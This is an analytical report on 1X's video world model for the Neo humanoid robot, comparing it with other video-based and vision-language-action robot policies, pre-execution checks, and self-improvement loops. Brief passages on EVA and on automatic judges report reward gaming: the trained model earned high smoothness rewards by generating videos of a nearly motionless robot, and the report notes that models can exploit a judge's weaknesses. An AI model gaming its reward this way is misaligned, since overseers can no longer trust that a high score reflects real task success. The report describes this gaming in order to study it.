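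General measures of video quality predict success less well. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 measures, including sharpness and visual appeal, into one score. The score agreed well with human judgments of the videos (a correlation of 0.825, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), but its correlation with success was only 0.360 when the video models planned a simulated robot's movements. The study tested just six models as planners, too few to tell a weak correlation from a strong one. A polished video can also be useless. In *MiraBench* (2026), some clips rated excellent for motion show a robot wiggling smoothly without ever moving its gripper towards the target.

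The strongest evidence against 1X's hypothesis seems to come from Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dream.exe*. They generated videos for 101 kitchen tasks, converted them into movements and ran those in a simulator. AI judges rated the videos for physical plausibility, and across the video models this rating had almost no correlation with success (−0.03). LTX 2.3 ranked first for plausibility but last for success, completing 3.9% of tasks.

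Four people also rated videos from each model, and their ratings fit 1X's hypothesis much better. They ranked LTX 2.3 last for plausibility. Across all 11 model versions, the published averages give a correlation with success of about 0.64 for the plausibility ratings and about 0.88 for the raters' guesses at how well the robot would do. Zhao and colleagues write that the human ratings confirm the mismatch between looks and success, but these figures suggest that people can predict a good deal of the robot's success from the videos. 1X also used people, who had to consider both whether the task was completed and how the video looked. 1X's results therefore don't justify replacing those people with an untested AI judge.

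*Dream.exe* also shows that a robot can fail even when the video is perfect. When Zhao and colleagues converted recordings of successful simulated attempts, instead of generated videos, into robot actions, the robot succeeded 60.4% of the time. The success rate rose to 98.1% when they replaced the estimated depth with the simulator's exact values. Their conversion method tracks points in the video and doesn't use an IDM like 1X's, so these rates don't apply to Neo. But Neo also misjudges distances in videos that look successful, and choosing between such videos won't help if the depth is wrong in all of them.

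### Checking a video before Neo moves

The clip is finished before Neo starts, so a person or a program can inspect the plan and stop it.

| What to check | Example of a fault | Who or what could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Neo lifts the tissue box | Person or vision-language model |
| Result | The door is still shut at the end | Person or vision-language model |
| Objects | A cup moves before the hand touches it | Person or vision-language model |
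| Neo's body | The forearm stretches | Person, vision-language model or IDM |
| Movement | A joint turns faster than its motor can | Program that reads the IDM's output |
| Room | Someone has moved the cup since the starting frame | Program that compares a new camera image |

1X suggests using a vision-language model as an automatic judge. Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4o five to seven frames from each 7.5-second video and asked it to consider physical accuracy, the match with the instruction, and whether objects suddenly appear or disappear. A fault lasting half a second could fall between two frames. Their prompt also makes GPT-4o choose one of three videos even if all are bad. A judge for Neo should be able to reject every video, especially for tasks like brushing someone's hair.

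A program can check the recovered movements more exactly. Suppose the IDM gives these angles for Neo's elbow in five frames, at 16 frames a second: 10, 11, 12, 20 and 14 degrees. The speeds between frames are 16, 16, 128 and −96 degrees per second. If the joint's speed limit is 100 degrees per second, the program can reject the video without recognizing the objects in it. The fault is even clearer in the acceleration, which goes from 0 to 1,792 and then to −3,584 degrees per second squared. The program should run this check before 1X averages the IDM's overlapping estimates, since averaging could hide the jump.

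1X says it uses the IDM's "metrics and rejection sampling to enforce kinematic correctness". Rejection sampling means generating a video, testing it, and discarding it if it fails. 1X doesn't name the metrics or give a threshold. It didn't filter videos in the trials it reports, so its success rates may understate what the system can do with rejection sampling. Each rejected video would add about 12 seconds to the wait if the server generated replacements one at a time. Generating them in parallel would avoid most of that delay but need more computing power.

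Combining several checks helps. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2026) used models that generate a video and its movements together, and scored four candidates on whether the movements were smooth and within limits, whether an IDM recovered similar movements from the video, and how much progress the last frame showed. On one set of tasks, choosing by the total score raised success from 3 to 12 out of 50 attempts. Choosing by progress alone gave 10 successes, agreement with the IDM 8, and smoothness 5. On a larger set with 2,000 attempts, success rose only from 75.1% to 78.3%, and each attempt took 3.5 times as long.

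Neo couldn't use the agreement check in that form, because its movements already come from the IDM and would always match. 1X could instead give the IDM's movements to its 2025 evaluator and reject any plan the evaluator predicts will fail. If the evaluator correctly predicted 70% of successes and 70% of failures, and 30% of plans worked, it would accept 21% of all plans correctly and another 21% wrongly, so half of the accepted plans would work. 1X doesn't say it has tried this, and the 2025 evaluator did poorly on unfamiliar objects, which are common in the tasks 1XWM is meant for.

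Inspection works best for catching mistakes in the plan. It is much less useful when the plan is right but the hand ends up a centimetre from the handle.

### Using the IDM to train the video model

Generating several videos for every request takes a lot of computation. EVA instead uses the IDM's output during training so that the video model produces fewer bad videos. In *Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted a 14-billion-parameter video model to their robots. They trained an IDM on robot demonstrations, then froze it so that it couldn't change along with the videos.

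For each starting image and instruction, the video model generates eight videos. The IDM recovers the movements, and a program gives each video a reward:

reward = −(0.5 × jerk + 0.25 × acceleration + 2 × excess speed + 1 × excess acceleration)

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so it is high when a movement is shaky. The last two terms count only speed and acceleration beyond the robot's limits. The program then compares each reward R with those of the other seven videos:

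advantage = (R − average reward) / standard deviation

If the average is −10 and the standard deviation is 4, a video with a reward of −4 has an advantage of 1.5. Training makes the model more likely to generate videos with a positive advantage and less likely to generate those with a negative one. A further penalty keeps the model close to its original version. The robot doesn't have to move during this training, which took about six days on eight GPUs for the simulated tasks.

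People rated videos from before and after the training without knowing which was which. The share they considered perfect rose from 68.1% to 83.8%. On 21 simulated tasks, with 50 trials each, success rose from 45.8% to 52.3%. It rose by a similar amount with a second IDM that wasn't used in the training, so the video model hadn't just learned to make videos that suited the first one. Success also improved on a real two-armed robot, including tasks that weren't in its training data.

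This is better evidence for 1X's hypothesis than 1X's own trials because it includes 1,050 attempts for each version and blind ratings of the videos. It also shows that success can rise much less than video quality. Dividing the success rate by the share of perfect videos gives an estimate of q, which was 67% before the training and 62% after. These estimates are rough because people rated different videos from the ones the robot followed, and the robot replanned during each task. But they suggest that EVA mainly reduced the number of bad videos and did little to prevent failures when the video was good.

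Wang and colleagues also compared EVA with choosing between videos. On three tasks, the original model succeeded 53.0% of the time with one video and 63.3% when a program chose the best of four by the same reward. The EVA model reached 65.0% with a single video. Smoothing the movements that the IDM recovered from the original model's videos didn't help, and the success rate was 51.7%. Training Neo's video model as EVA does could bring much of the benefit of choosing between videos without lengthening the wait before each action. 1X already has the two models it would need, but doesn't say it has done this.

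A robot that hardly moves can score well on this reward because its movements are very smooth. When Wang and colleagues trained for too long, some high-scoring videos showed an almost motionless robot, and others showed wrong contacts or a misshapen arm. They decided when to stop by checking in a separate set of videos that the robot kept its shape and made progress on the task.

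## How does this design compare with other ways of controlling a robot?

1X argues that VLAs learn little about how things move before they train on robot recordings. Captioned pictures can teach a model to recognize a jug and a glass, but a still picture doesn't show how the water moves when someone tips the jug. The model has to learn this from robot data, and 1X writes that even tasks people find simple require tens of thousands of hours of recordings. It adds that developers often give VLAs extra training in spatial reasoning, as 1X did with Redwood.

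In *mimic-video*, Pai, Achenbach and colleagues tested this argument by building two policies with the same kind of action network and the same robot recordings. One started from a video model, and the other, a VLA, started from a model trained on images and text. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the video-based policy succeeded 93.9% of the time and the VLA 85.9%. The video-based policy needed a tenth of the robot data to match the VLA's best result. But each of its training steps took about 70 times as much computation, and the VLA lacked the large-scale robot training that the strongest VLAs receive.

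The best reply to 1X is that VLAs with that training work very well. OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA from 2025, reached 96.9% on the same LIBERO tasks and beat mimic-video. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* reports 98.5% for its video-based system, LingBot-VA, on a larger selection of LIBERO tasks, but the VLAs π0.5 and X-VLA reach 96.9% and 98.1%. With scores this high, it is hard to tell from LIBERO which approach is better. VLAs also do well on some real chores, and 1X has shown nothing as reliable as the laundry folding by Physical Intelligence, which developed π0.5.

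The video models do better on harder tests. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, LingBot-VA succeeded in 91.1% of attempts and π0.5 in 76.8% when the objects' positions varied. In November 2026, the video company Runway released the weights of Praxis-1, a 27-billion-parameter model that predicts video and movements together. According to Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026), it succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 attempts on NVIDIA's RoboLab-120 benchmark, a higher rate than any VLA with public weights. VLAs with private weights may do better.

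These results don't show that video models can do without large amounts of robot data, because Li and colleagues trained LingBot-VA on 16,000 hours of recordings from several kinds of robot before adapting it to any task. Runway has tested more directly whether web video can replace robot data. Its *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) argues that nobody can record enough of the unusual situations a household robot will meet, whereas video is almost unlimited. *Runway Praxis-1* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers, describes the experiment. After 1,000 hours of training on web video and some fine-tuning, the robot put objects down an average of 16.1 cm from the target. With 1,000 hours of teleoperated robot video instead, the error was 16.0 cm. Web video was therefore about as useful as robot video, though an error of 16 cm is too large to place cups on a shelf reliably.

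1X used far less robot data for 1XWM than it says VLAs need. But 1X doesn't report training a VLA on the same recordings and testing it on the same eight tasks, so we can't tell from its post whether a VLA would have done worse.

### UniPi and DreamGen

UniPi, described in the 2023 paper *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*, already had the main steps of 1XWM. Its video model takes the current image and an instruction, generates a few widely spaced frames, then fills in the frames between them. A small IDM recovers the movements from the frames. In one simulated test, a robot arm had to colour a block by dipping it into a bowl of paint and then put it in the right place. With combinations of instructions that weren't in the training data, UniPi completed 60.1% of the simpler placements, compared with 13.2% for the best of four other methods.

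UniPi did much worse on longer tasks. *Video Generators are Robot Policies* (Liang, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2025) lists its success rate on ten long LIBERO tasks as zero, compared with 85% for π0, the VLA that preceded π0.5. This may be due more to the video models of 2023 than to the design. Vidar, which has the same basic design, has since reached 71.1% on a selection of RoboTwin tasks.

DreamGen (2025) uses similar models to produce training data for a separate policy. It generates videos of a robot doing many tasks, labels them with estimated movements, and trains the policy on the result. The robot then runs only that policy, so it doesn't need to generate a video before acting. However, teaching it a new kind of task means generating more videos and training the policy again, whereas Neo can attempt a new request after about 12 seconds.

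1XWM uses roughly the same pair of models as DreamGen: a large existing video model adapted to one particular robot, and an IDM that compares two images. As in UniPi, the robot carries out the recovered movements directly, without DreamGen's separate policy. 1X also added a round of training on human egocentric video and rebuilt the IDM around a depth network.

### A finished video, in short pieces

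*Vidarc* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the finished video and the separate IDM but runs them in a closed loop. It starts with Vidar, which generates a whole clip at once. It retrains Vidar's video model to generate frames in order, each based only on earlier ones, so that the robot can act on a short piece of video before the rest exists. After each piece, the program replaces the generated frames in the video model's memory with what the camera saw. If someone has moved the cup, the next piece starts with the cup in its new place.

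The researchers tested this on a real two-armed robot by moving the target object during the attempt. Vidar, which works in open loop like 1XWM, never succeeded. Vidarc succeeded 40% of the time and π0.5 48%. The percentages would fit 25 attempts per system. With so few attempts, Vidarc and π0.5 may be equally good, but Vidar's failure is very unlikely to be due to chance. On familiar tasks where nobody moved anything, Vidar and Vidarc both succeeded 72% of the time and π0.5 48%.

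Vidarc's robot waited 3 seconds before it started to move, compared with 34 seconds for Vidar on the same GPU. Part of this gain came from removing the noise in 5 steps instead of 20. Each piece of video also covers only 0.8 seconds of movement, so Vidarc computes for 3.8 seconds for each second of movement. 1XWM needs 2.4 seconds, on more GPUs, and π0.5 needs 0.9 seconds. Vidarc reacts sooner than 1XWM, but its robot would still spend most of a long chore standing still.

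Two sets of tests suggest that video models have the biggest advantage over VLAs when robot data is scarce. In Feng and colleagues' simulated tests, with 20 recordings per RoboTwin task, the VLA π0.5 succeeded 52.9% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the video model Vidarc. Li and colleagues had 550 recordings per task, and in their easier setting π0.5 reached 82.7%, compared with 92.0% for the video model LingBot-VA. However, the two tests covered different selections of tasks.

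### The video model's internal features

As a video model removes noise, each of its layers turns the clip into lists of numbers called features, which represent properties such as the position and motion of objects. A small network can learn to estimate the robot's movements from these features, without a finished video.

Liang and colleagues' system, Video Policy, takes features from five layers of a video model at every denoising step. They tested it on 24 simulated kitchen tasks with 50 human demonstrations of each. When they fine-tuned the video model first and froze it before training the action network, the robot succeeded 63% of the time. Training both together gave 57%, and skipping the fine-tuning gave only 9%. They conclude that the video model is the real policy and that the action network mainly translates its features into actions. This supports 1X's decision to train its two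 models separately. But Video Policy still denoises the video step by step, so it saves little time.

Pai and colleagues' mimic-video stops removing noise from the video much earlier. Its action network can use features from a video that is still partly noise, or from pure noise, in which case the video model runs only once. On four simulated tasks, the pure-noise setting gave the best average result of any single setting. It takes 0.47 seconds on a powerful data-centre GPU to plan three seconds of movement.

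Pai and colleagues argue that a finished video is less useful than noise because generated videos contain small errors that were absent from the real video used to train the action network. When they gave the network features from real video of a successful attempt, the robot succeeded almost every time. 1X also trained its IDM on real recordings, so errors in generated clips could cause the same problem. Still, the best noise level varied by task, and choosing it for each task raised average success from 46.9% to 56.3%.

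Mimic-video was also tested on two real robot arms with humanlike hands, each with 16 joints. It succeeded at a packing task 72.2% of the time, while the comparable VLA succeeded 22.2% of the time. The action networks for the real tasks each learned from about two hours of recordings, though the video model had first trained on 200 hours from that type of robot.

### Video and movements from one model

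LingBot-VA puts video and movements into a single sequence. One part of the model predicts the next short stretch of video, and another uses that prediction and everything before it to work out the movements. The robot carries them out, and real camera images then enter the sequence, as in Vidarc. Because the model keeps earlier images and movements, it can track how many times the robot has wiped a plate or which box it has already opened. 1X lists this kind of memory as something Neo still needs.

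Li and colleagues gave LingBot-VA and π0.5 the same 50 demonstrations for each of six real-world tasks, including folding clothes and making breakfast. LingBot-VA succeeded in 59.2% of its 120 attempts and π0.5 in 39.2% of its 120, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. One cycle of LingBot-VA takes about half a second on a single GPU, partly because the model doesn't remove all the noise from the video it generates. In simulation, success fell from 92.9% to 48.3% when the researchers used video during training but had the model generate only movements at run time.

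*TAPESTRY* (Collins, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a video model to control a robot without having to generate a video, with better results. The premise is that the model's knowledge of how things move is already in its parameters. Video models divide each frame into small patches and process each patch as a list of numbers. *TAPESTRY* converts every robot command into the same format, so the video model can process it with its existing parameters. The model is trained to remove noise from video, from video and movements together, and from movements alone. When the robot is working, the model generates only movements, in one step. More steps made the movements shakier, because the model had learned from video to add fine detail that smooth robot movements don't have.

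TAPESTRY takes 0.084 seconds to generate 16 commands on a consumer GPU. DreamZero, which generates video as well as commands, took 3.7 seconds on the same GPU even after the researchers sped it up. On three tasks with demonstrations, a real robot running TAPESTRY succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts. In three new situations, such as putting a Lego brick on a boomerang, it succeeded in 10 of 15. A version trained without the large collection of human and robot video failed all 15. This difference is good evidence for 1X's belief that video helps robots handle new situations, but TAPESTRY doesn't generate a video for the robot to follow.

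Generating the video may still make learning easier. After the same short training on LIBERO, a version of TAPESTRY that generated video reached 78%, while the normal version reached 58%. The normal version needed much longer training to reach 76%.

The table shows how long each system computes before the robot can carry out the next part of its plan.

| System | What the movements come from | Computing time | Movement planned | Hardware |
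|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1XWM | Finished video | 12 s | 5 s | Several GPUs, type not published |
| Vidarc | Finished video in short pieces | 3.0 s | 0.8 s | One A100 |
| mimic-video | Internal features | 0.47 s | 3 s | One H200 |
| LingBot-VA | Partly noisy video | 0.5 s | 16 commands | One RTX 5880 Ada |
| TAPESTRY | Image and instruction | 0.084 s | 16 commands | One RTX 5090 |
| π0.5 (VLA) | Image and instruction | 0.48 s | 0.5 s | One A100 |

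The success rates are much harder to compare with Neo's. Most LIBERO scores come from a simulated arm doing tasks for which the model had dozens of demonstrations, whereas 1X says Neo had none for seven of its eight tasks. Even tasks that sound alike can differ a lot. TAPESTRY's robot poured a golf ball out of a bowl in four of five attempts, while Neo failed 30 times to pour cereal. But a golf ball rolls out in one piece, and TAPESTRY's robot had wrist cameras and training recordings that included a little pouring.

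### Do separate stages compound errors?

Collins and colleagues object that systems like UniPi and DreamGen compound errors across two stages. This sounds plausible. If 80% of videos are good and the IDM correctly converts 80% of those, only 64% of attempts can succeed. They also object that these systems need slow video generation while the robot is working, but DreamGen generates its videos before the robot starts.

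However, a model that generates video and movements together can still plan the wrong thing and then do it, as DreamZero did when it picked up the bread before opening the oven. TAPESTRY's main experiments don't include a system that finishes the video before passing it to a separate IDM, so they don't measure how much the separation reduces performance.

*OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. It introduces a framework in which the order of video and movements can change while the video model, robot data and training objective stay the same. Stanford University's *OpenWAM* website gives the average success on four sets of LIBERO tasks.

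| Order | How the model works | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Video first | Generates a video, then movements based on it | 98.6% |
| Movements first | Generates movements, then a video based on them | 96.8% |
| Together | Generates both at once, each influencing the other | 97.6% |
| Independent | Generates both without either influencing the other | 98.0% |

Generating the video first did not lower the success rate. On a real two-armed robot that made toast, finished a small Rubik's cube and sorted cups, the video-first version succeeded 92.1% of the time and the combined version 91.9%.

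In those tests, the video and action networks were still part of one model and exchanged information. Yu and colleagues also tried a separately trained IDM, which is closer to 1X's design. On familiar simulated tasks, this separation lowered the score from 97.8% for the combined video-first model to 95.4%.

They then froze the IDM and combined it with video models adapted to four new tasks. The robot succeeded in 94.0% of 200 attempts, about the same as complete policies trained for each task (93.0%). The 94.0% figure is from the website and updates the 84.0% reported in the October paper.

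This worked only when the IDM received no instruction or earlier history and was trained on many varied movements, including some failures. An IDM trained on the varied data but also given the instruction and history reached 47.0%. One given neither, but trained only on successful demonstrations, reached 44.5%. On two tasks that required turning on a stove and putting a pan on it, the demonstration-only IDM turned on the stove in all 100 attempts but placed the pan correctly in only 4. Trained on varied data instead, it placed the pan correctly in 95. Near the pan, the demonstration-only IDM was off by about a centimetre even with a perfect video, while the one trained on varied data was off by less than half a centimetre.

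1X made the same two choices for its IDM. The OpenWAM results are the best independent evidence for these choices, although all the IDM tests were in simulation. Yu and colleagues' IDM also receives the robot's joint positions, and their robot looks again after each short movement. Neo follows a five-second plan without looking again, so a small early error has more time to grow.

The objection about speed is much stronger. Every alternative in the table starts moving the robot sooner than 1XWM does, and all but Vidarc do so within about half a second. Some might not need a server. NVIDIA says a four-billion-parameter version of its Cosmos 3 model, which predicts movements and future camera images together, can run at 15 updates a second on a Jetson Thor, the computer Neo already carries.

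### What 1X gets from keeping the models apart

A finished video lets a person or program check the plan before Neo moves. TAPESTRY generates no video while it controls the robot, so nobody can see in advance that it has misunderstood "pull tissue". Mimic-video can finish its clip for viewing, but this takes extra time, and the robot doesn't use the finished frames. Even a system that generates video and movements together may produce movements that don't match its video. 1XWM derives Neo's movements from the video, so the video shows the plan Neo will try to follow.

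Separate models also make it easier to use different kinds of data. LingBot-VA and TAPESTRY can train on video without movement labels too, but 1X can collect random play to train the IDM without risking the video model learning to generate it.

The biggest practical advantage may be that 1X can replace the video model. Its IDM takes ordinary images, so it should work with any video model that shows Neo accurately from the right viewpoint. By contrast, mimic-video's action network depends on the features of one particular video model and would need retraining if that model were replaced. OpenWAM's IDM works with other video models, but only if they use the same compressed video format.

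1X may soon make such a switch, since it plans to train its own video models from scratch. In *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for training from scratch because models made to generate attractive videos preserve visual detail better than information about how actions change the world. They trained LingBot-VA 2.0 this way and report that it can learn new tasks from 10 to 15 demonstrations. The model also prepares the next movements while the robot carries out the current ones, and uses the latest camera image to correct its prediction. A similar method could let 1X's server prepare Neo's next clip early without assuming that the current movement will succeed.

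## Can Neo teach itself new tasks this way?

1X hopes that Neo will eventually get better at chores by attempting them. At the end of the January post, 1X describes a "flywheel" in which Neo's own experience drives its exploration, evaluation and training, so that progress no longer depends on demonstrations by skilled people. Neither the post nor 1X's press release, headlined "NEO's Starting to Learn On Its Own", reports a test in which Neo practised a task and then did it better.

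The post only outlines this loop, but it might work as follows. Someone asks Neo to open a sliding door. The server generates a video and extracts the movements, and Neo tries them. A person or program then judges whether the door is open. If it is, 1X adds the recording to the video model's training data, with the request as its caption. After more training, the model should generate a workable video more often, so Neo succeeds more often and 1X gets more recordings.

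Unlike web video, such a recording shows Neo itself opening a door, seen through its own camera. The IDM could also learn from the failures.

The video model already generates overly optimistic videos, and training it only on recordings of successes would reinforce that. 1X could keep the failures as well, with captions such as "Neo pulls the handle but the door stays shut".

Successes also come disproportionately from the easy cases. If the tissue lies flat in half of Neo's attempts and Neo always fails at those, none of its successful recordings shows how to pick up a flat tissue. Even if training on those recordings made Neo perfect with upright tissues, its overall success rate might not rise above 50%.

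### What is a low success rate worth?

1X writes that "nonzero success across a broad set of tasks" is enough to start the loop. At a success rate of 10%, 100 attempts yield about 10 successful recordings, but at 0%, no number of attempts yields any.

The table shows how long one robot would need to record 50 successes, the number of demonstrations LingBot-VA had for each of its real-world tasks. It assumes that each attempt takes 17 seconds, as in January, and that putting everything back takes another 30 seconds. The last column assumes that the judge accepts every success but mistakes 5% of failures for successes.

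| Success rate | Attempts for 50 successes | Time for one robot | Accepted recordings that show a real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 6.5 hours | 69% |
| 1 in 30 | 1,500 | 20 hours | 41% |
| 1% | 5,000 | 65 hours | 17% |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 27 days | 2% |
| 0% | No number is enough | – | 0% |

A hundred Neos could complete the 27 days of attempts in under seven hours, but they wouldn't improve the last column, so the judge still has to be better when success is rarer.

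Neo's 30 failures at pouring cereal don't rule out a low but nonzero success rate, so the loop might still start with that task. 1X could also make the task easier at first, for example with a wider bowl, or have an operator record the first successes. Those recordings would be ordinary demonstrations, though, which the loop is supposed to reduce the need for.

### Judges, resets and broken glasses

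The vision-language model that 1X suggests for choosing among generated videos might also judge recordings of real attempts. That is easier in one way, because the outcome has already happened. A program could probably recognize an open door, but it would have more trouble deciding whether a shirt is less creased than before or whether a dish is clean on the side Neo's camera can't see.

The 2025 evaluator predicts the outcome of planned movements, so it isn't a ready-made judge of finished ones. An accuracy of 70% would also be too low. If Neo succeeded in 10% of its attempts, a judge with 70% accuracy on both successes and failures would accept 27 failures for every 7 successes, and training on those recordings could make Neo worse. A model can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, as EVA's model did when it earned high rewards with videos of a robot that hardly moved.

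Some tasks are easy to reset because Neo can usefully practice them in both directions, such as putting an orange in a lunch box and taking it out, or opening and closing a door. But if Neo spills cereal, someone has to sweep it up. If a person has to reset the scene and judge the result, the loop may not save any work. At a 10% success rate, that person would spend nearly eight minutes on each successful recording, and an operator could probably demonstrate a five-second movement several times in that time.

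The 500 attempts in the table's first row also include 450 failures, a rate that is tolerable with a bag of chips but not with wine glasses. Neo's soft body reduces the danger to people, but it won't protect a glass that Neo knocks off the counter. 1X could let Neo practise with plastic cups in its own buildings, but the practice would be less varied than in real homes.

| Part of the loop | What 1X has shown |
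|---|---|
| Attempts that sometimes succeed | Six of the eight tasks it measured |
| A reliable judge | Success counts from its own trials, but no test of an automatic judge on them |
| Safe attempts | A soft robot, but no count of accidents or damage |
| Resets | No account of Neo restoring a scene by itself |
| Enough robots | A working factory, but no count of robots practising with 1XWM |
| Improvement from practice | No success rates from before and after |

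1X has therefore shown that the loop has a starting point. Only a result in the last row would show Neo teaching itself. 1X could get one from a fairly small experiment by measuring Neo's success at opening a door, training on Neo's own attempts, and measuring again with a different door.

### "Any prompt" and today's robots

When 1X announced the system, Børnich said that Neo could turn any prompt into new actions. The spokesperson's more cautious statement about today's robots, made to TechCrunch a day later, is easier to reconcile with his claim if the spokesperson was talking about learning. Neo can attempt an unfamiliar task as soon as the server has prepared the movements. Getting better at it takes longer, because 1X has to collect recordings, retrain a model with 14 billion parameters and send out the new version. If Neo fails to scrub a dish, it probably won't have improved by the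 next day. Once 1X has retrained the model, though, every Neo that uses it could benefit from what one of them recorded.

Eric Jang, who announced his departure from 1X nine days after the launch, was optimistic but more measured than Børnich. He wrote that the company's recent work, including 1XWM, showed "a realistic path towards the product working", which suggests he thought the product wasn't working yet.

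### The World Model Lab

Sam Sinha leads the research group that 1X set up in June 2026 to train its own video models. He was previously a founding research scientist at Luma AI, which makes image and video generators. In the announcement, Børnich says the fastest way to full autonomy is to "own the entire stack", including the video model. Training its own model would free 1X from depending on what an existing model happened to learn from the web.

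The lab's plan includes a version of the January loop. The plan uses "on-policy" data, meaning recordings of Neo acting under its own current model. 1X also wants to use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If a judge rewards Neo for opening the door, the process is much the same as the January loop and needs an equally reliable judge.

But the plan also includes recordings from "dexterous" remote operation. In January, 1X had presented Neo's own experience as a way past the limits of expert demonstrations. By June it wanted both, which makes sense given Neo's zero success rates for drawing and pouring. An operator can provide successful examples of tasks where Neo has none, and once Neo succeeds occasionally, its own attempts can add variety.

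The lab's slogan that robotics "is not a fine-tuning problem" doesn't fit well with training Neo on its own attempts. Neo will always make its newest attempts after the large first round of training. To use them, 1X must either train the existing model further, which is a kind of fine-tuning, or repeatedly pay to train a large model from scratch. It may do both, with frequent small updates and an occasional new model.

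1X writes that the size of its robot fleet is "no longer the bottleneck" for collecting data, now that its factory is running. The company doesn't say how many robots are collecting data or how many hours they have recorded, and the announcement contains no results from a new model.

### New hands, old question

In July, 1X introduced hands for Neo. The company says they will ship on every Neo and will "make data the only barrier to capabilities". In 1X's videos, Neo picks up coins, zips a jacket, plugs in a USB-C charger and pours tea from a kettle.

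Neo's new hands would suit a robot that learns by trial and error. In many robot hands, gears reduce the motor's speed by a factor of 100 or 200, and friction in those gears keeps the motor from registering most of what the fingers touch. The new hands reduce it by a factor of about 5 to 15, so a push on a finger reaches the motor and the hand can measure it. 1X says every grasp therefore arrives "pre-labeled". The label covers the force and position of the fingers, so it could help a judge detect that a cup has slipped, but not that Neo has picked up the wrong cup.

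Durability also matters, since thousands of attempts mean thousands of collisions. 1X says it has run finger assemblies through millions of test cycles and that the hands are waterproof. In July it had made hundreds of hands and could make 10,000 during the year. That is enough for 5,000 robots, half the number customers ordered in the first five days.

However, Neo wasn't acting on its own in the videos. According to *这个机器人的手，有点灵活过头了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, WIRED found that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance and that people controlled others remotely. 1X doesn't mention this in its post. It writes that Neo can now do "virtually any task a human can do with their hands", which readers could easily take as a claim about autonomy.

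A programmed movement shows that the hand can make a certain motion when everything is in its expected place. If an operator can pour tea through Neo, the hardware is good enough for that task, and the remaining problem is control. Neither method shows that 1XWM has improved at pouring since January. The Next Web's *1X's new hands try to solve the part that actually matters* (2026) likewise calls the hardware impressive and the chores and autonomy "another matter".

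### Who will control Neo in customers' homes?

In early November, Neo had not yet reached customers' homes, but some 1X employees had detached Neo heads in theirs. Koetsier describes a video of one that was rejected because of a factory defect. Someone asks it to choose a film, and it operates the television's menus and starts *The Lord of the Rings*. Other employees have connected such heads to the rest of their homes. This shows that Neo's conversation software can be useful, but the heads can't test 1XWM because they have no arms.

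*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), a Russian article published by Компьютерра in late October, takes its examples of Neo doing chores from journalists' tests, although its headline says that humanoids have finally arrived in people's apartments. In one test, a Wall Street Journal reporter spent a day with Neo as it put forks in a dishwasher, wiped a table and folded her sweater, controlled throughout by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. In another, for the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, Neo lost its balance and failed to pick something up from the floor. These were early robots, so the tests are weak evidence of what the Neo that 1X will deliver can do.

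1X tells buyers that Neo works autonomously by default. Компьютерра lists Neo's initial abilities as opening doors, fetching things, switching on lights, talking and finding its way around. Laundry, cleaning and kitchen work require further training.

That first group closely resembles the jobs 1X built Redwood for, and fits iFixit's description of Redwood as Neo's model. 1X's research page, which gives 1XWM the central role, may describe newer software or the company's direction. The systems could also share the work, with Redwood handling familiar jobs quickly, 1XWM attempting unusual requests and operators taking over the rest. 1X has not said whether it divides the work this way, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of a customer's Neo will run on 1XWM.

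The operators will provide a separate learning loop. An owner chooses a chore and a time in the app, an operator connects and does the chore through Neo, and 1X uses the recording for training. Almost every session should yield a success, so Neo doesn't have to succeed by chance first. However, the loop requires paid staff and owners who will let operators see inside their homes. Børnich argues that 1X can't improve the product without customers' data. Компьютерра reports that operators can connect only with permission and at the agreed time, that the software can blur people, and that owners can declare rooms off limits. Those safeguards concern remote sessions, and if 1X also wants to learn from Neo's autonomous attempts, it will need recordings from the rest of the day.

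爱范儿 considers this a realistic way to get a robot into homes early and improve it there, but warns that Neo could remain a transitional product forever. The delay before each movement may give owners a clue to what is controlling their robot. A pause of 12 seconds or more would suggest 1XWM rather than Redwood or an operator.
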